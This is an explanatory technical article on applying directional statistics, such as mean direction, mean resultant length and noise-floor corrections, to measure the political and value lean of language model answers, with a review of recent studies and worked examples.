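# Measuring the Lean of Language Model Outputs with Circular and Spherical Statistics

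## Language models, vectors and the idea of a lean

Directional statistics is the branch of statistics that deals with directions, such as compass bearings, times on a clock face and arrows in space. Ornithologists use it to study where birds migrate and which way their nests face. In principle, the same methods can also be applied to text from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Software can turn a paragraph into a list of numbers, and those numbers can serve as the coordinates of an arrow.

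A lean is a systematic tendency of a model's outputs towards one side, taken over many topics. To look for one, someone might ask a model a hundred contested questions on subjects such as taxes, abortion, policing and immigration, then check whether the answers favour one side, which side, and how consistently. One lopsided answer about the minimum wage is not a lean, since it may come from the evidence on that topic or from a quirk of the wording. A lean is also specific to a topic space, which is the set of topics the claim covers and the weight given to each. A model could lean left on economic questions and show no lean on foreign policy.

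### Vectors, embeddings and activations

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a page (the origin) to a point. The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that researchers often give to language models, produces a two-number vector. Its economic coordinate runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and its social coordinate from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

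The arrow from the origin to a respondent at (−3, −4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5, by Pythagoras. Dividing both coordinates by 5 gives (−0.6, −0.8), which is a unit vector because its length is 1. It records the arrow's direction but not its strength. A much milder respondent at (−0.3, −0.4) has the same unit vector.

Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors agree in direction. Multiply the matching coordinates, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

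cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For the unit vectors (−0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6) it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16°. The same formula works for vectors with any number of coordinates.

A text embedding is a vector of that sort, assigned by a model to a piece of text so that similar texts get similar vectors. *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025), for example, used an OpenAI embedding model that turns each text into a unit vector of 1,536 numbers. The information lies in how the vectors are positioned relative to one another, and no single number means "left-wing" or "formal". *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) recommends analysing embeddings on the unit sphere,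 the set of all vectors of length 1, when comparing them by cosine similarity. On that sphere, straight-line distance and cosine similarity rank pairs of texts in the same order, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ.

A language model processes text in layers, and an activation is the vector of internal values it computes at one layer. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) pooled activations from the last eight layers of three open models and found that the pooled vectors hardly varied in length, which supports treating direction as the main carrier of meaning. Researchers can also change activations to see how the output changes. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) did this and moved models' answers towards other ideological positions in several languages.

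### Why angles need their own statistics

The bearings 359° and 1° both point almost due north, but their ordinary average, (359 + 1)/2 = 180°, points due south. The arithmetic fails because 0° and 360° are the same direction, even though they are 360 apart as numbers. Choosing a different zero only moves the problem to another part of the circle.

Political directions have the same problem. If we measure angles on the Political Compass anticlockwise from "economic right", an answer at 10° is right-wing and slightly authoritarian, and one at 350° is right-wing and slightly libertarian. Their ordinary average is 180°, which is due left.

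The political scientists Gill and Hangartner (2010), in *Circular Data in Political Science and How to Handle It*, give a real case: the hour of gun crimes in Pittsburgh between 1987 and 1998. The crimes cluster around midnight, yet their ordinary mean falls a little after noon, when there were few. The circular mean falls late in the evening. (Gill and Hangartner print 10:15 p.m., although the −0.21 radians they give for the same quantity works out nearer to 11:12.)

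The solution is to average unit vectors instead of angles. We represent each angle θ by the unit vector (cos θ, sin θ), average each coordinate separately, and take the direction of the resulting vector. For 359° and 1°, the sines cancel and the cosines average 0.9998, so the mean vector points to 0°, as it should. The same method works for unit vectors with 1,536 coordinates.

### From a hundred answers to one measurement

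Any measurement of lean has five steps: choose topics, elicit answers, turn each answer into a vector, summarise the vectors, and compare the summary with a baseline. A fault at any step can produce a lean that has little to do with the model, or hide a lean the model does have. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) is a recent example that follows these steps, though it does not use directional statistics. It examines how much emphasis eight models give to the arguments on each side of a debate.

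The topics were 28 debating motions, such as the abolition of capital punishment, with 243 standard arguments for and against. The choice of topics matters because it can change the measured lean. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared eight models with Swiss political parties on a voting-advice questionnaire and on real popular votes. On the questionnaire, the models generally agreed most with left-wing parties, but on the popular votes they were closest to centrist ones.

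Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan turned each motion into a neutral question and asked it five times at each of six length settings, which gave 6,645 usable responses. Free prose is slow to score, so many studies ask for multiple-choice answers instead, but the order of the options can then affect the result. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) calculated that a model that ignored the Political Compass statements and always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, and so would misleadingly appear authoritarian. They therefore averaged over four arrangements of the options and their labels, which brings such a model's score back to the origin.

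An answer's vector can get its direction from a questionnaire's scoring key, an embedding or an activation, and these directions may differ. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan had a separate language model mark which of the standard arguments each response asserted, dismissed or left out. The model agreed with two human annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other. For motions that fitted a social axis, an economic axis or both, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan then assigned the two sides to opposite poles. Only 9 of the 28 motions bore on economics, so there is much less evidence for the economic coordinate than for the social one.

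Answers are usually summarised by an average. When the answers are represented as unit vectors, the direction of their average shows which way they lean, and its length, called the mean resultant length or R̄, measures how consistently they lean that way on a scale from 0 to 1. A short average can be misread, because strong answers that point in opposite directions also produce one. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan summarised each axis separately as a "tilt", counting libertarian and left-wing arguments as positive and their opposites as negative.

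The last step corrects for an imbalance in the list of standard arguments, which contained slightly more libertarian than authoritarian points (89 to 83) and slightly more left-wing than right-wing ones (41 to 36). A model that treated every argument alike would therefore show a baseline tilt of +0.040 on the social axis and +0.063 on the economic axis. The correction changes little for most models. But on the measure that counts only which arguments a model included, it changes the sign for xAI's Grok 4, which was left of zero but 0.048 below the baseline. The headline finding that every model leans left on every measure therefore holds relative to zero, but has this one exception relative to the baseline.

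Zero on a questionnaire is not a natural neutral point either. Debevc and colleagues note that the Political Compass has hardly changed since 2001, and that its origin need not match the average opinion of any public today.

### What studies of political lean report

The first studies, from 2023 and 2024, relied mostly on questionnaires and placed most chat models left of centre. Hartmann and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 630 statements from European voting-advice tools and found a left-libertarian lean and an overlap of more than 72% with the Green parties of Germany and the Netherlands, according to *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) lists several more studies, including one from 2024 in which David Rozado gave eleven political tests to 24 models and got mostly left-of-centre answers. In *Measuring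 Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) then checked the questionnaires against three measures of free text: similarity to the vocabulary of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, the slant of policy recommendations, and sentiment towards 290 public figures. Conversational models came out left of centre on all four methods. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, scored near the centre on the questionnaires and mildly left on the other measures. Rozado suspects that their incoherent answers made their questionnaire results less clear. These findings are now dated because they concern models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

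Work from 2026 finds the same general direction and gives more evidence of how stable it is. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, audited 26 models and put 96.3% of them in the libertarian-left quadrant of the Political Compass. When they reworded the prompt for seven of the models, differences between models still explained over 90% of the variation in scores. "Libertarian" may be the wrong word, because across models the compass's social axis had almost no correlation with another test's authority scale but a strong correlation (0.72) with that test's scale of cultural progressivism. Debevc and colleagues varied far more than the wording, testing eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages with 300 set-ups per condition. Most of these models also leaned libertarian-left, but changing the language alone often moved the coordinates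 by 0.5 to 0.8 points. They also measured the share of statements on which a model's most likely answer fell on the libertarian-left side, where chance is 0.50. On economic statements, this share rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.71 in the largest, so even the most consistent model in the set gave about three answers in ten that pointed the other way.

### How far directional statistics has reached this question

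A literature search in December 2026 found no study that scales each of a model's answers over many topics to length 1, then uses R̄ and a uniformity test (a test of whether directions are spread evenly over a circle or sphere) to check whether the answers share a lean. The parts of this method exist in separate literatures.

The closest use of R̄ on model outputs is by Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*. They asked a model the same question ten times, embedded the ten answers, scaled the embeddings to length 1 and computed R̄. From R̄ they estimated the concentration κ of a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the standard bell-shaped distribution around one direction on a sphere, and used 1/κ as a score of the model's uncertainty. The score performed as well as or better than an established method that groups answers by meaning. A study of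 lean would need nearly the same computation, but on answers to different questions. Ten near-identical answers to "What is the capital of France?" give an R̄ close to 1, which shows only that the model repeats itself.

Other papers use the same mathematics for less closely related purposes. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) uses resultant length to measure how alike the vectors for individual pieces of text become inside a model. *Steer-to-Detect* fits the von Mises–Fisher distribution to activations to tell human from machine writing, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses the same distribution to find directions that represent concepts. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) arranges models' values around a circle, with compatible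 values close together and opposed ones, such as risk-taking and rule-following, across from each other. This arrangement describes how the values relate, but it does not show whether a model's answers favour one side of the circle.

Among studies of political bias, *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) comes closest to measuring lean this way. It reports average shift vectors and a measure of "directional consistency" on the Political Compass, but these describe how a model's position changes when researchers instruct it to endorse a moral value instead of rejecting it. A model with no lean of its own could still shift very consistently under such instructions.

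The best precedent for a directional analysis of political positions is Gill and Hangartner's study of German parties. They used the directions in which parties wanted to move policy, estimated from manifestos for the 16 federal elections between 1949 and 2005, on a plane with an economic and a social axis. They discarded the strength of each preference and modelled only the angle. The liberal FDP was about 49° from the Greens and about 165° from the Christian Democrats, nearly the opposite direction, although the FDP and the Christian Democrats both count as right of centre on a single left–right scale. Their method would need little change to work on a language model's answers, but those answers are harder to trust as data than manifestos. A party writes its own manifesto, whereas a model's answer also depends on who asks, in which language and with which options listed first.

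## What direction an answer has

Gill and Hangartner could give a German party an angle because researchers had already scored its manifesto on two axes. A model's answer about rent control has no predefined axes, so someone has to choose them. The main options are a sign on one axis, an angle on a two-axis questionnaire, an angle on a circle of values, and a unit vector from a text embedding. These schemes can give the same answer quite different directions, and each loses some information.

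### A sign on one axis

The simplest scheme records only which side an answer falls on, for instance +1 for left and −1 for right. A line has only two unit vectors, so an answer's direction is its side. If a model's answers fall on the left for 70 of 100 topics and on the right for 30, the average is (70 − 30)/100 = +0.4.

This method is easy to audit, since anyone can read the list and dispute how an item is coded. But it cannot represent a principle that cuts across the left-right axis. By the usual American coding, a model that opposes both gun control and drug prohibition gets one right-wing mark and one left-wing mark, so it looks undecided, though a libertarian would find the two positions consistent. The method also has no sign for an answer like "it depends on how the law is written". An analyst has to score that answer 0 or leave it out, and the choice affects the average.

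### An angle on the Political Compass

A second axis gives the libertarian somewhere to go. The 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test include 18 on personal social values, 14 on the economy and 12 on wider society. The rest deal with the respondent's country and the world (7), sex (6) and religion (5). Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no midpoint. The website does not publish its scoring formula, as Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, note, so some researchers use a reverse-engineered version. In the one behind *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, 17 propositions carry weights on the economic axis and 45 on the social axis. The formula includes starting constants of 0.38 (economic) and 2.41 (social), and divides by 8.0 and 19.5 respectively to bring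 the scores into the test's usual range. The angle is then

θ = atan2(social, economic),

which is the angle whose tangent is social/economic, taken in the correct quadrant. For the respondent at (−3, −4) it is 233°, measured anticlockwise from "economic right".

The two axes have 17 and 45 propositions, which add up to the questionnaire's 62, so each proposition counts towards only one axis. A single answer can therefore move a model's score left, right, up or down, but not diagonally, and the 233° direction describes all the answers combined. If the unit vectors come from 300 runs of the same questionnaire, R̄ measures how consistent the model is across runs. A model can have a high R̄ by repeating the same mixture of left-wing and right-wing answers in every run. Measuring consistency across topics requires economic and social items for each topic.

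The angle also assumes that one point on the economic axis is equivalent to one point on the social axis, but the test doesn't guarantee this. Halving every economic score would move the respondent at (−3, −4) to (−1.5, −4) and change the angle from 233° to 249°. The angle means very little close to the origin. A sideways move of 0.8 points, which a change of language could cause in the Gemma and Qwen models, turns the angle by 9° for a model 5 points from the origin but by 39° for a model 1 point from it.

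It is also unclear how much of the score reflects politics. Kamal and colleagues collected 2,693 test results from four small open models while varying the instruction, the sampling settings and the fine-tuning (further training on new text). The sampling settings had little effect, but the wording of the instruction and fine-tuning both changed the scores. Surprisingly, the subject of the new text made little difference. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets with political content and four without. All four non-political datasets significantly shifted Llama 3's social score, as did three of the political ones, and all eight shifted Mistral's scores. Kamal and colleagues point out that people do not change their position on the compass after reading mathematical formulae. I would not extend the exact figures to today's much larger models, but the result suggests that the test partly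 records habits of answering.

### An angle on a circle of values

Political axes describe policies, while *Basic Human Values*, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, describes the motives behind them and already arranges these motives in a circle. It identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognise. In order around the circle, they are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (tolerance and concern for all people and for nature). Neighbouring values are compatible, so pursuing achievement tends to help someone pursue power. Values on opposite sides conflict, as seeking novelty does with keeping old customs.

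Two broader oppositions summarise the circle: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus concern for others. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. The values are also related to political views. Among more than 35,000 European respondents, support for gay people's freedom to live as they wish was associated with universalism and hedonism, and opposition with conformity and tradition.

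The theory fixes the order of the values but not their exact angles, so researchers usually space them equally. A later version, which Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues set out in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, has 19 values. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, place value number k at 2πk/19 radians and define the distance between two values as the shorter arc between them, divided by π:

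d(i, j) = (2/19) · min(|i − j|, 19 − |i − j|)

Because 19 is odd, no value has an exact opposite, and the largest possible distance is 18/19, or about 0.95.

An answer that expresses one value takes that value's angle, but an answer that mixes values can take the angle of one it never mentioned. If the original ten values are spaced 36° apart with self-direction at 0°, security is at 180° and universalism is at 324°. When a model's answer on refugees appeals equally to tolerance (universalism) and public safety (security), the average of the two unit vectors has a length of only 0.31 and points to 252°, the angle for tradition. If the analyst then scales this vector up to length 1, nothing in the data shows that its direction came from a conflict between two other values.

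An angle can also fail to capture stance. The texts that Yeste and Rosso used had labels for whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained. They merged the two labels because they only wanted to know which values were present. That was reasonable for their purpose, but with merged labels, praise of tradition and an attack on tradition would have the same angle. About half of the sentences in their data expressed no value and so would have no angle.

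### Whether models' values follow the circle

Schwartz's evidence comes from people. If the values are arranged differently inside a language model, an angle on his circle may not describe the model's answers well.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Geometry* with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. They built a set of almost 26,000 questions covering 20 values (the refined 19 plus one on objectivity). Each question has one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral towards it. They derived a steering vector for each value from 200 of its questions, subtracted the average of all 20 vectors, scaled the results to length 1 and computed the cosine between every pair. If the values sit 18° apart on a circle, two values k steps apart should have a cosine of cos(k × 18°), which is 0.95 for neighbours,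 0 at five steps and −1 at ten.

They compared the 190 observed cosines with the predicted ones by Spearman correlation, which checks whether two lists put their items in the same order. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions:

| How the vectors were made | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in activations, using sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
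| Plain average difference in activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Vectors optimised directly to change answers (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

So the circle is present, but only roughly. The p-value for the best result, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because it treats the 190 pairs as independent when they all come from 20 vectors. Newer models tended to score higher than older ones of similar size, from 0.20 for Falcon-7B to 0.46 for Qwen3.5-9B. The drop after instruction tuning complicates the study of lean, since the chatbots people use are instruction-tuned. The optimised vectors changed the model's answers about as well as the others did but showed almost no trace of the circle, so a vector that moves answers towards a value does not necessarily indicate where that value lies.

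Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, asked a related question about the original ten values, mainly using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took 26,334 opening questions from real conversations and had the model answer them both with no special instruction and with an instruction to prioritise a particular value. A second model sorted the responses into those that expressed the value and those that did not. For each value, the average difference in activations between these two groups gave an "intrinsic" vector without the instruction and a "prompted" vector with it. They then split each pair of vectors into a shared axis and an axis for the difference between them.

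The ten shared axes formed a rough circle, and two dimensions captured 72.5% of their variance. Han and colleagues rotated and rescaled this layout and the theoretical one to match as closely as possible, and got an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 for Schwartz's four broad domains. Four domains are fairly easy to line up when rotation and scale are free, so I put more weight on the finding that all ten values also fitted better than random arrangements. The difference axes did not form a circle. Prompting added much the same thing for every value (the differences between prompted and intrinsic vectors had an average cosine of 0.476), and this addition seems to have more to do with obeying instructions than with values. A study that tells a model to answer as someone who cherishes tradition will therefore partly measure how the model follows instructions.

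There is also evidence against the circle. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* extracted values from the free text of 33 models under 21 profiles and tested how well Schwartz's categories explained the pattern. On a fit index where 1 is perfect and about 0.9 is the usual threshold, his four broad groups scored 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. The study's own five factors scored 0.68, still a poor fit. The comparison was also somewhat biased against Schwartz, because an embedding model assigned terms to his values. I read all this as support for using the circle as a rough map. It can be used to distinguish neighbours from opposites, but a difference of 20° or 30° between two models probably means nothing.

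*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses where models sit on the circle, which the results above do not show. Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the models with about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey in a space of ten Schwartz values. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range or beyond it. Most were further from their closest country than the two most different countries were from each other. About 92% of the gap came from a shift in the average position. Even so, Zhang and colleagues argue against describing a model by its average alone, because its answers to subjective questions vary when the question is repeated. Someone who asks each question once would mistake random variation for the answer's direction.

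### Unit vectors from text embeddings

An embedding gives any answer a direction in hundreds of dimensions, without a questionnaire or a list of values. It captures nuances that a four-point scale cannot, but most of the information it captures is not about which side the answer takes.

In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe distinguish semantic similarity, which is high when two texts are about the same thing, from preferential similarity, which is high when the same person would endorse both. One of their examples uses a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A standard embedding model gave this statement a similarity of 0.87 with a near copy that swaps "legal" for "illegal" and gives religion a place in politics, but only 0.82 with a paraphrase of the original.

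They made 875 such sets from the opinions of real participants in online deliberations and checked how often the embedding placed the agreeing statement closer. Guessing would give 50%. The best of four widely used embedding models scored 48.3%, and the others 26.7%, 8.2% and 6.3%. On ordinary pairs of statements from the same platforms, the four scored between 58% and 65%. People also approved more often of statements close to their own. This is probably because people who agree tend to use the same words. When wording and stance conflict, the embedding mostly reflects the wording.

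The mathematics is simple. Suppose a few dimensions of the embedding carry stance and all the others carry topic, wording and style. For unit vectors, cosine similarity is then a sum of two parts:

cos(a, b) = (agreement in the stance dimensions) + (agreement in all the other dimensions)

Cosine similarity gives equal weight to the stance part of an embedding and to the rest, which covers far more dimensions. But the embedding does contain stance. When participants' votes on a topic were available, Blair and colleagues used them to learn a projection that kept only a few dimensions of the unchanged embedding. In that projection, the near copy's similarity fell from 0.87 to −0.74, and the agreeing statement's rose to 0.99.

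Embedding a hundred answers on a hundred topics and averaging the unit vectors would not adequately measure lean. The answers would point in different directions largely because they are about different things, and any direction they shared might only be the one that nearly all embeddings share.

### Subtracting matched texts

One remedy that needs no votes is to write matched texts for and against each proposal and subtract one embedding from the other. A made-up example with four coordinates shows why this works. The first coordinate represents the topic, the second the verb ("ban" or "allow"), the third the word "never", and the fourth the stance, where positive numbers mean opposition to the thing being banned or allowed.

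| Text | Topic | Verb | "Never" | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Never ban it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Allow it | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Never allow it | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

"Ban it" has a cosine of 0.96 with its opposite, "never ban it", but only 0.79 with "never allow it", which agrees with it. Subtracting "never ban it" from "ban it" cancels the topic and the verb, leaving (0, 0, −0.2, 0.2). This is a big improvement, but half of what remains comes from the word "never". An analyst who used this difference as the direction would shift the score of any answer without "never" towards the ban.

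Averaging in the other pair fixes this. "Never allow it" minus "allow it" is (0, 0, 0.2, 0.2), and the average of the two differences is (0, 0, 0, 0.2), which contains only stance. Real embeddings are less tidy, so this would take many paraphrases per topic, matched for length and tone. The crossed design also tests whether the embedding captures stance at all. If an embedding only added up the contributions of individual words, the fourth column would be empty and the two differences would cancel to zero, leaving no stance to measure.

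An answer's score is the dot product of two vectors: the answer's embedding minus the midpoint of the matched texts, and the stance direction scaled to length 1. A positive score means the answer is closer to the opposing side than the midpoint is.

The analyst also has to label which side of each topic is left-wing, since "ban it" is usually left-wing for handguns and right-wing for abortion. Even then, the stance directions for different topics may not be parallel. If the handgun direction is at right angles to the rent control direction, a model that gives left-wing answers on both still gets two perpendicular vectors, so a perfectly consistent lean produces a low R̄. The safe option is to reduce each topic to its score, which puts the answers back on a single axis. Keeping the full vectors makes sense only if one political direction holds across topics.

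### What scaling to length 1 removes

Scaling answers to unit vectors removes their strength, so "agree" and "strongly agree" count the same on the Political Compass. In an embedding, an answer very close to the midpoint counts as much as a strongly opinionated one.

Scaling every answer to length 1 can reverse a result. Suppose a model answers ten questions on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). It leans slightly left on seven, at −0.1, and strongly right on three, at +0.9. The ordinary average is (−0.7 + 2.7)/10 = +0.2, a lean to the right. After scaling, seven answers count as −1 and three as +1, so the average is −0.4, a lean to the left. Both averages are correct, but the first measures the overall weight of opinion and the second measures how often the model takes each side. Which one matters depends on the use. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about one topic at a time may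 hardly notice the seven slight leans but will notice a strong one.

Faint answers also have the least reliable direction, because a small change in the prompt can move them across the midpoint. An exactly neutral answer has no direction, because finding one would require dividing by the answer's length, which is 0. A study can set a minimum strength below which an answer counts as neutral, or multiply each unit vector by the answer's strength before averaging. Researchers have to fix the minimum in advance, because otherwise it is easy to pick one that gives the desired lean.

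### Forced choice and free text

In free text, a model can present both sides of an issue without choosing one, but the Political Compass has no neutral option. Suppose a model writes about 20 topics, taking the left-wing side on 4, the right-wing side on 2 and giving balanced answers on 14. If left-wing answers score 1, right-wing answers −1 and balanced answers 0, its average is (4 − 2)/20 = 0.1 to the left. If the model then answers a questionnaire on the same topics without a midpoint, and a slight preference tips all 14 balanced answers to the left, the average becomes (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8. The higher score reflects a real tendency, but users might never see it in the model's prose.

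Real models answer differently in the two formats. In 2024 Röttger and colleagues compared them for GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B and found that open-ended answers were more right-leaning and libertarian, according to *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*. These models are old, and I expect the size of the difference has changed since. More recently, Han and colleagues added their intrinsic value vectors to a model's activations and measured the effect with the same 40 items in both formats. Averaged over five languages, the scores rose by 1.74 on a six-point questionnaire scale, about a third of its range, but by only 0.98 on a ten-point scale for free text, about a tenth. The scales are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a tendency appears stronger in questionnaire answers than in free text.

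Some models refuse to tick a box, or answer with something unusable, and these failures are not random. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Llama-3.1-8B failed to give a usable answer almost 60 times as often in Russian as in English. If these failures fall mainly on the most contested topics, the lean measured in Russian is based on less contested questions than the lean measured in English.

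A ranking is a stricter kind of forced choice. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models sort 140 value statements into nine columns from −4 to +4, with a fixed number of places in each column. A model that approves of everything cannot show it, because putting one statement higher means putting another lower. Because the places are fixed, every completed sort, written as a vector of 140 numbers, has a mean of 0 and a length of √640, or about 25.3. The sorts therefore differ only in direction, and scaling them to length 1 loses nothing. The method cannot record whether the respondent cares about any of the statements. Zheng and colleagues also found that a model could match the human pattern well overall but poorly in particular regions of the value circle, and that prompt phrasing mattered here too.

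Free text avoids forcing a preference, but a rater, usually another language model, then has to decide whether a paragraph with four arguments for and three against is balanced or leans. A model used as the rater may have a lean of its own.

### Choosing, weighting and wording the topics

Suppose a model takes the left-wing side on 80% of economic questions and the right-wing side on 80% of questions about crime. With ten questions of each kind, the two leans cancel and the average is 0. With 30 economic questions and 10 on crime, the same model averages (18 − 6)/40 = 0.3 to the left. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* summarises work by Ceron and colleagues (2024) that found a similar split in larger models, which were left-wing on climate and right-wing on law and order.

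One remedy is to average within each domain first and then across domains, which gives 0 in both cases. But the weights then depend on how the domains are defined, such as whether climate is its own domain or part of the economy. The Political Compass implicitly makes such a choice, with 18 propositions on personal social values and 5 on religion. There is no neutral list of political topics to sample from, so a study that reports a lean needs to state its list and weights. A careful study would also recompute the result under other plausible weights to check whether the lean changes sign, which would mean that the topic space produced it.

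Wording is another problem, known to survey researchers since the 1940s. An American survey by Rugg asked half of its respondents whether to forbid public speeches against democracy and the other half whether to allow them. Only 54% would forbid the speeches, but 75% would not allow them. Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016), in *Positive vs. Negative*, found similar effects in a field experiment with 31,112 users of a real voting-advice tool for the Dutch city of Utrecht. They reversed the wording of 16 of the 30 statements, for example by asking whether the city should ban polluting cars from the centre instead of allowing them in. This changed the answers significantly, mostly among users with less education and interest in politics. In a thesis on such tools, Bruinsma found that positive or negative wording also changed which party the tool matched to a user, and concluded that the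 design of these tools cannot be neutral.

These are results about people, and models need not share the same quirks. But any general habit of agreeing or disagreeing will do the same damage. Let p be a model's real position, with positive numbers for left, and let b be its tendency to agree with whatever it reads. Let k be +1 for statements where agreement is left-wing and −1 for statements where agreement is right-wing. The model's scored answer to a statement is then p + kb, and its average over the whole questionnaire is

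p + b · (average of k).

If 35 of 50 statements are worded so that agreement is left-wing, and the other 15 so that it is right-wing, the average of k is (35 − 15)/50 = 0.4. A model with no position (p = 0) and a strong habit of agreeing (b = 0.5) then scores +0.2 and looks left-wing. A model with the same habit that leans right (p = −0.2) scores 0 and looks neutral. With equal numbers of both kinds of statement, the average of k is 0 and the habit does not affect the overall score. Asking about every topic in both wordings is safer still, because the habit then cancels within each topic and cannot appear as a left lean on some topics and a right lean on others.

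## Mean direction and mean resultant length

Once every answer is a unit vector, adding the vectors gives both the direction of a lean and its consistency. If x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the unit vectors for n answers, their average is

m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The mean resultant length, R̄, is the length of m. The mean direction is the unit vector m/R̄.

Suppose five answers lie on a plane like the Political Compass. Two are due left (180°), one is left-libertarian (225°), one is purely libertarian (270°) and one is due right (0°).

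| Answer | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 225° | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | −1.71 | −1.71 |

The sum has length √(1.71² + 1.71²) ≈ 2.41, so R̄ ≈ 2.41/5 ≈ 0.48. The sum's coordinates are equal and negative, so the mean direction is 225°.

R̄ is also the average cosine of the angle between each answer and the mean direction. In the example, the cosines are 0.71, 0.71, 1, 0.71 and −0.71, which average 0.48. *Cartesian Statistics on Spheres* (Beran, 2025) defines the mean direction as the unit vector with the smallest average squared distance from the data, and that minimum average is 2(1 − R̄). Neither the mean direction nor R̄ requires an assumption about how the answers are distributed.

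On a single left-right axis, R̄ is |2q − 1|, where q is the share of answers on the left. The earlier model with 70 left-wing and 30 right-wing answers therefore has an R̄ of 0.4. At that value, one side already gets more than twice as many answers as the other. The largest Gemma model that Debevc and colleagues tested, with 71% of its economic answers on one side, would have an R̄ of 0.42.

### The noise floor

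R̄ is never negative, and in a small sample it can be large by chance. To see how large, square the length of the sum. Multiplying out gives n² dot products. In n of them an answer meets itself, with a cosine of 1, and the other n(n − 1) are cosines between distinct answers. If c̄ is the average of those, then

‖x₁ + … + xₙ‖² = n + n(n − 1)c̄

and dividing by n² gives

R̄² = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) · c̄

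If the answers are independent and have no common direction, c̄ is 0 on average, so R̄² is 1/n on average and R̄ is about 1/√n. This is the noise floor. It is 0.45 for 5 answers, 0.20 for 25, 0.10 for 100 and 0.05 for 400, whether the vectors have two coordinates or 1,536. (Strictly, 1/√n is the root-mean-square value. The plain average is a little lower, about 0.89/√n on a circle.)

The R̄ of 0.48 in the example is therefore barely above what five random directions would produce. Solving the identity for c̄ removes the part that comes from sample size:

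c̄ = (nR̄² − 1) / (n − 1)

For the five answers this is only 0.04. *Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution* (Jabbar, Jiang and Popov, 2026) shows that this formula is an unbiased estimate of the squared resultant length of the population the answers come from. Its square root is a corrected R̄, which is 0.20 for the five answers. The correction hardly matters for the 70–30 split of 100 answers, where it lowers R̄ only from 0.40 to 0.39. When a model's c̄ is negative, its corrected R̄ is 0. An average over many models should keep the negative values of c̄, since setting them to 0 would bring back the upward bias.

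Neuroscientists have the same problem when they measure how consistently brain signals line up. In *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls*, Bastos and Schoffelen simulated recordings with between 5 and 500 trials. A measure based on vector length was higher and more variable with few trials, but the measure based on pairs, which is the same quantity as c̄, did not have this bias.

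Comparing language models by mean resultant length can mislead when they give different numbers of usable answers. If one model answers all 100 questions and another refuses 75 of them, their noise floors are 0.10 and 0.20, so the second can appear to lean more consistently just because it refuses more. One remedy is to compare c̄ instead. Another is to draw random subsamples from the larger set so that both sets have the same number of observations, as *Impaired recruitment of dopamine neurons during working memory in mice* did.

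Unequal topic weights also raise the noise floor. If the weights w₁, …, wₙ add up to 1, R̄ is the length of the weighted sum and the floor becomes √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). Putting half the total weight on 5 of 100 topics raises the floor from 0.10 to 0.23, about the same as with 19 equally weighted topics.

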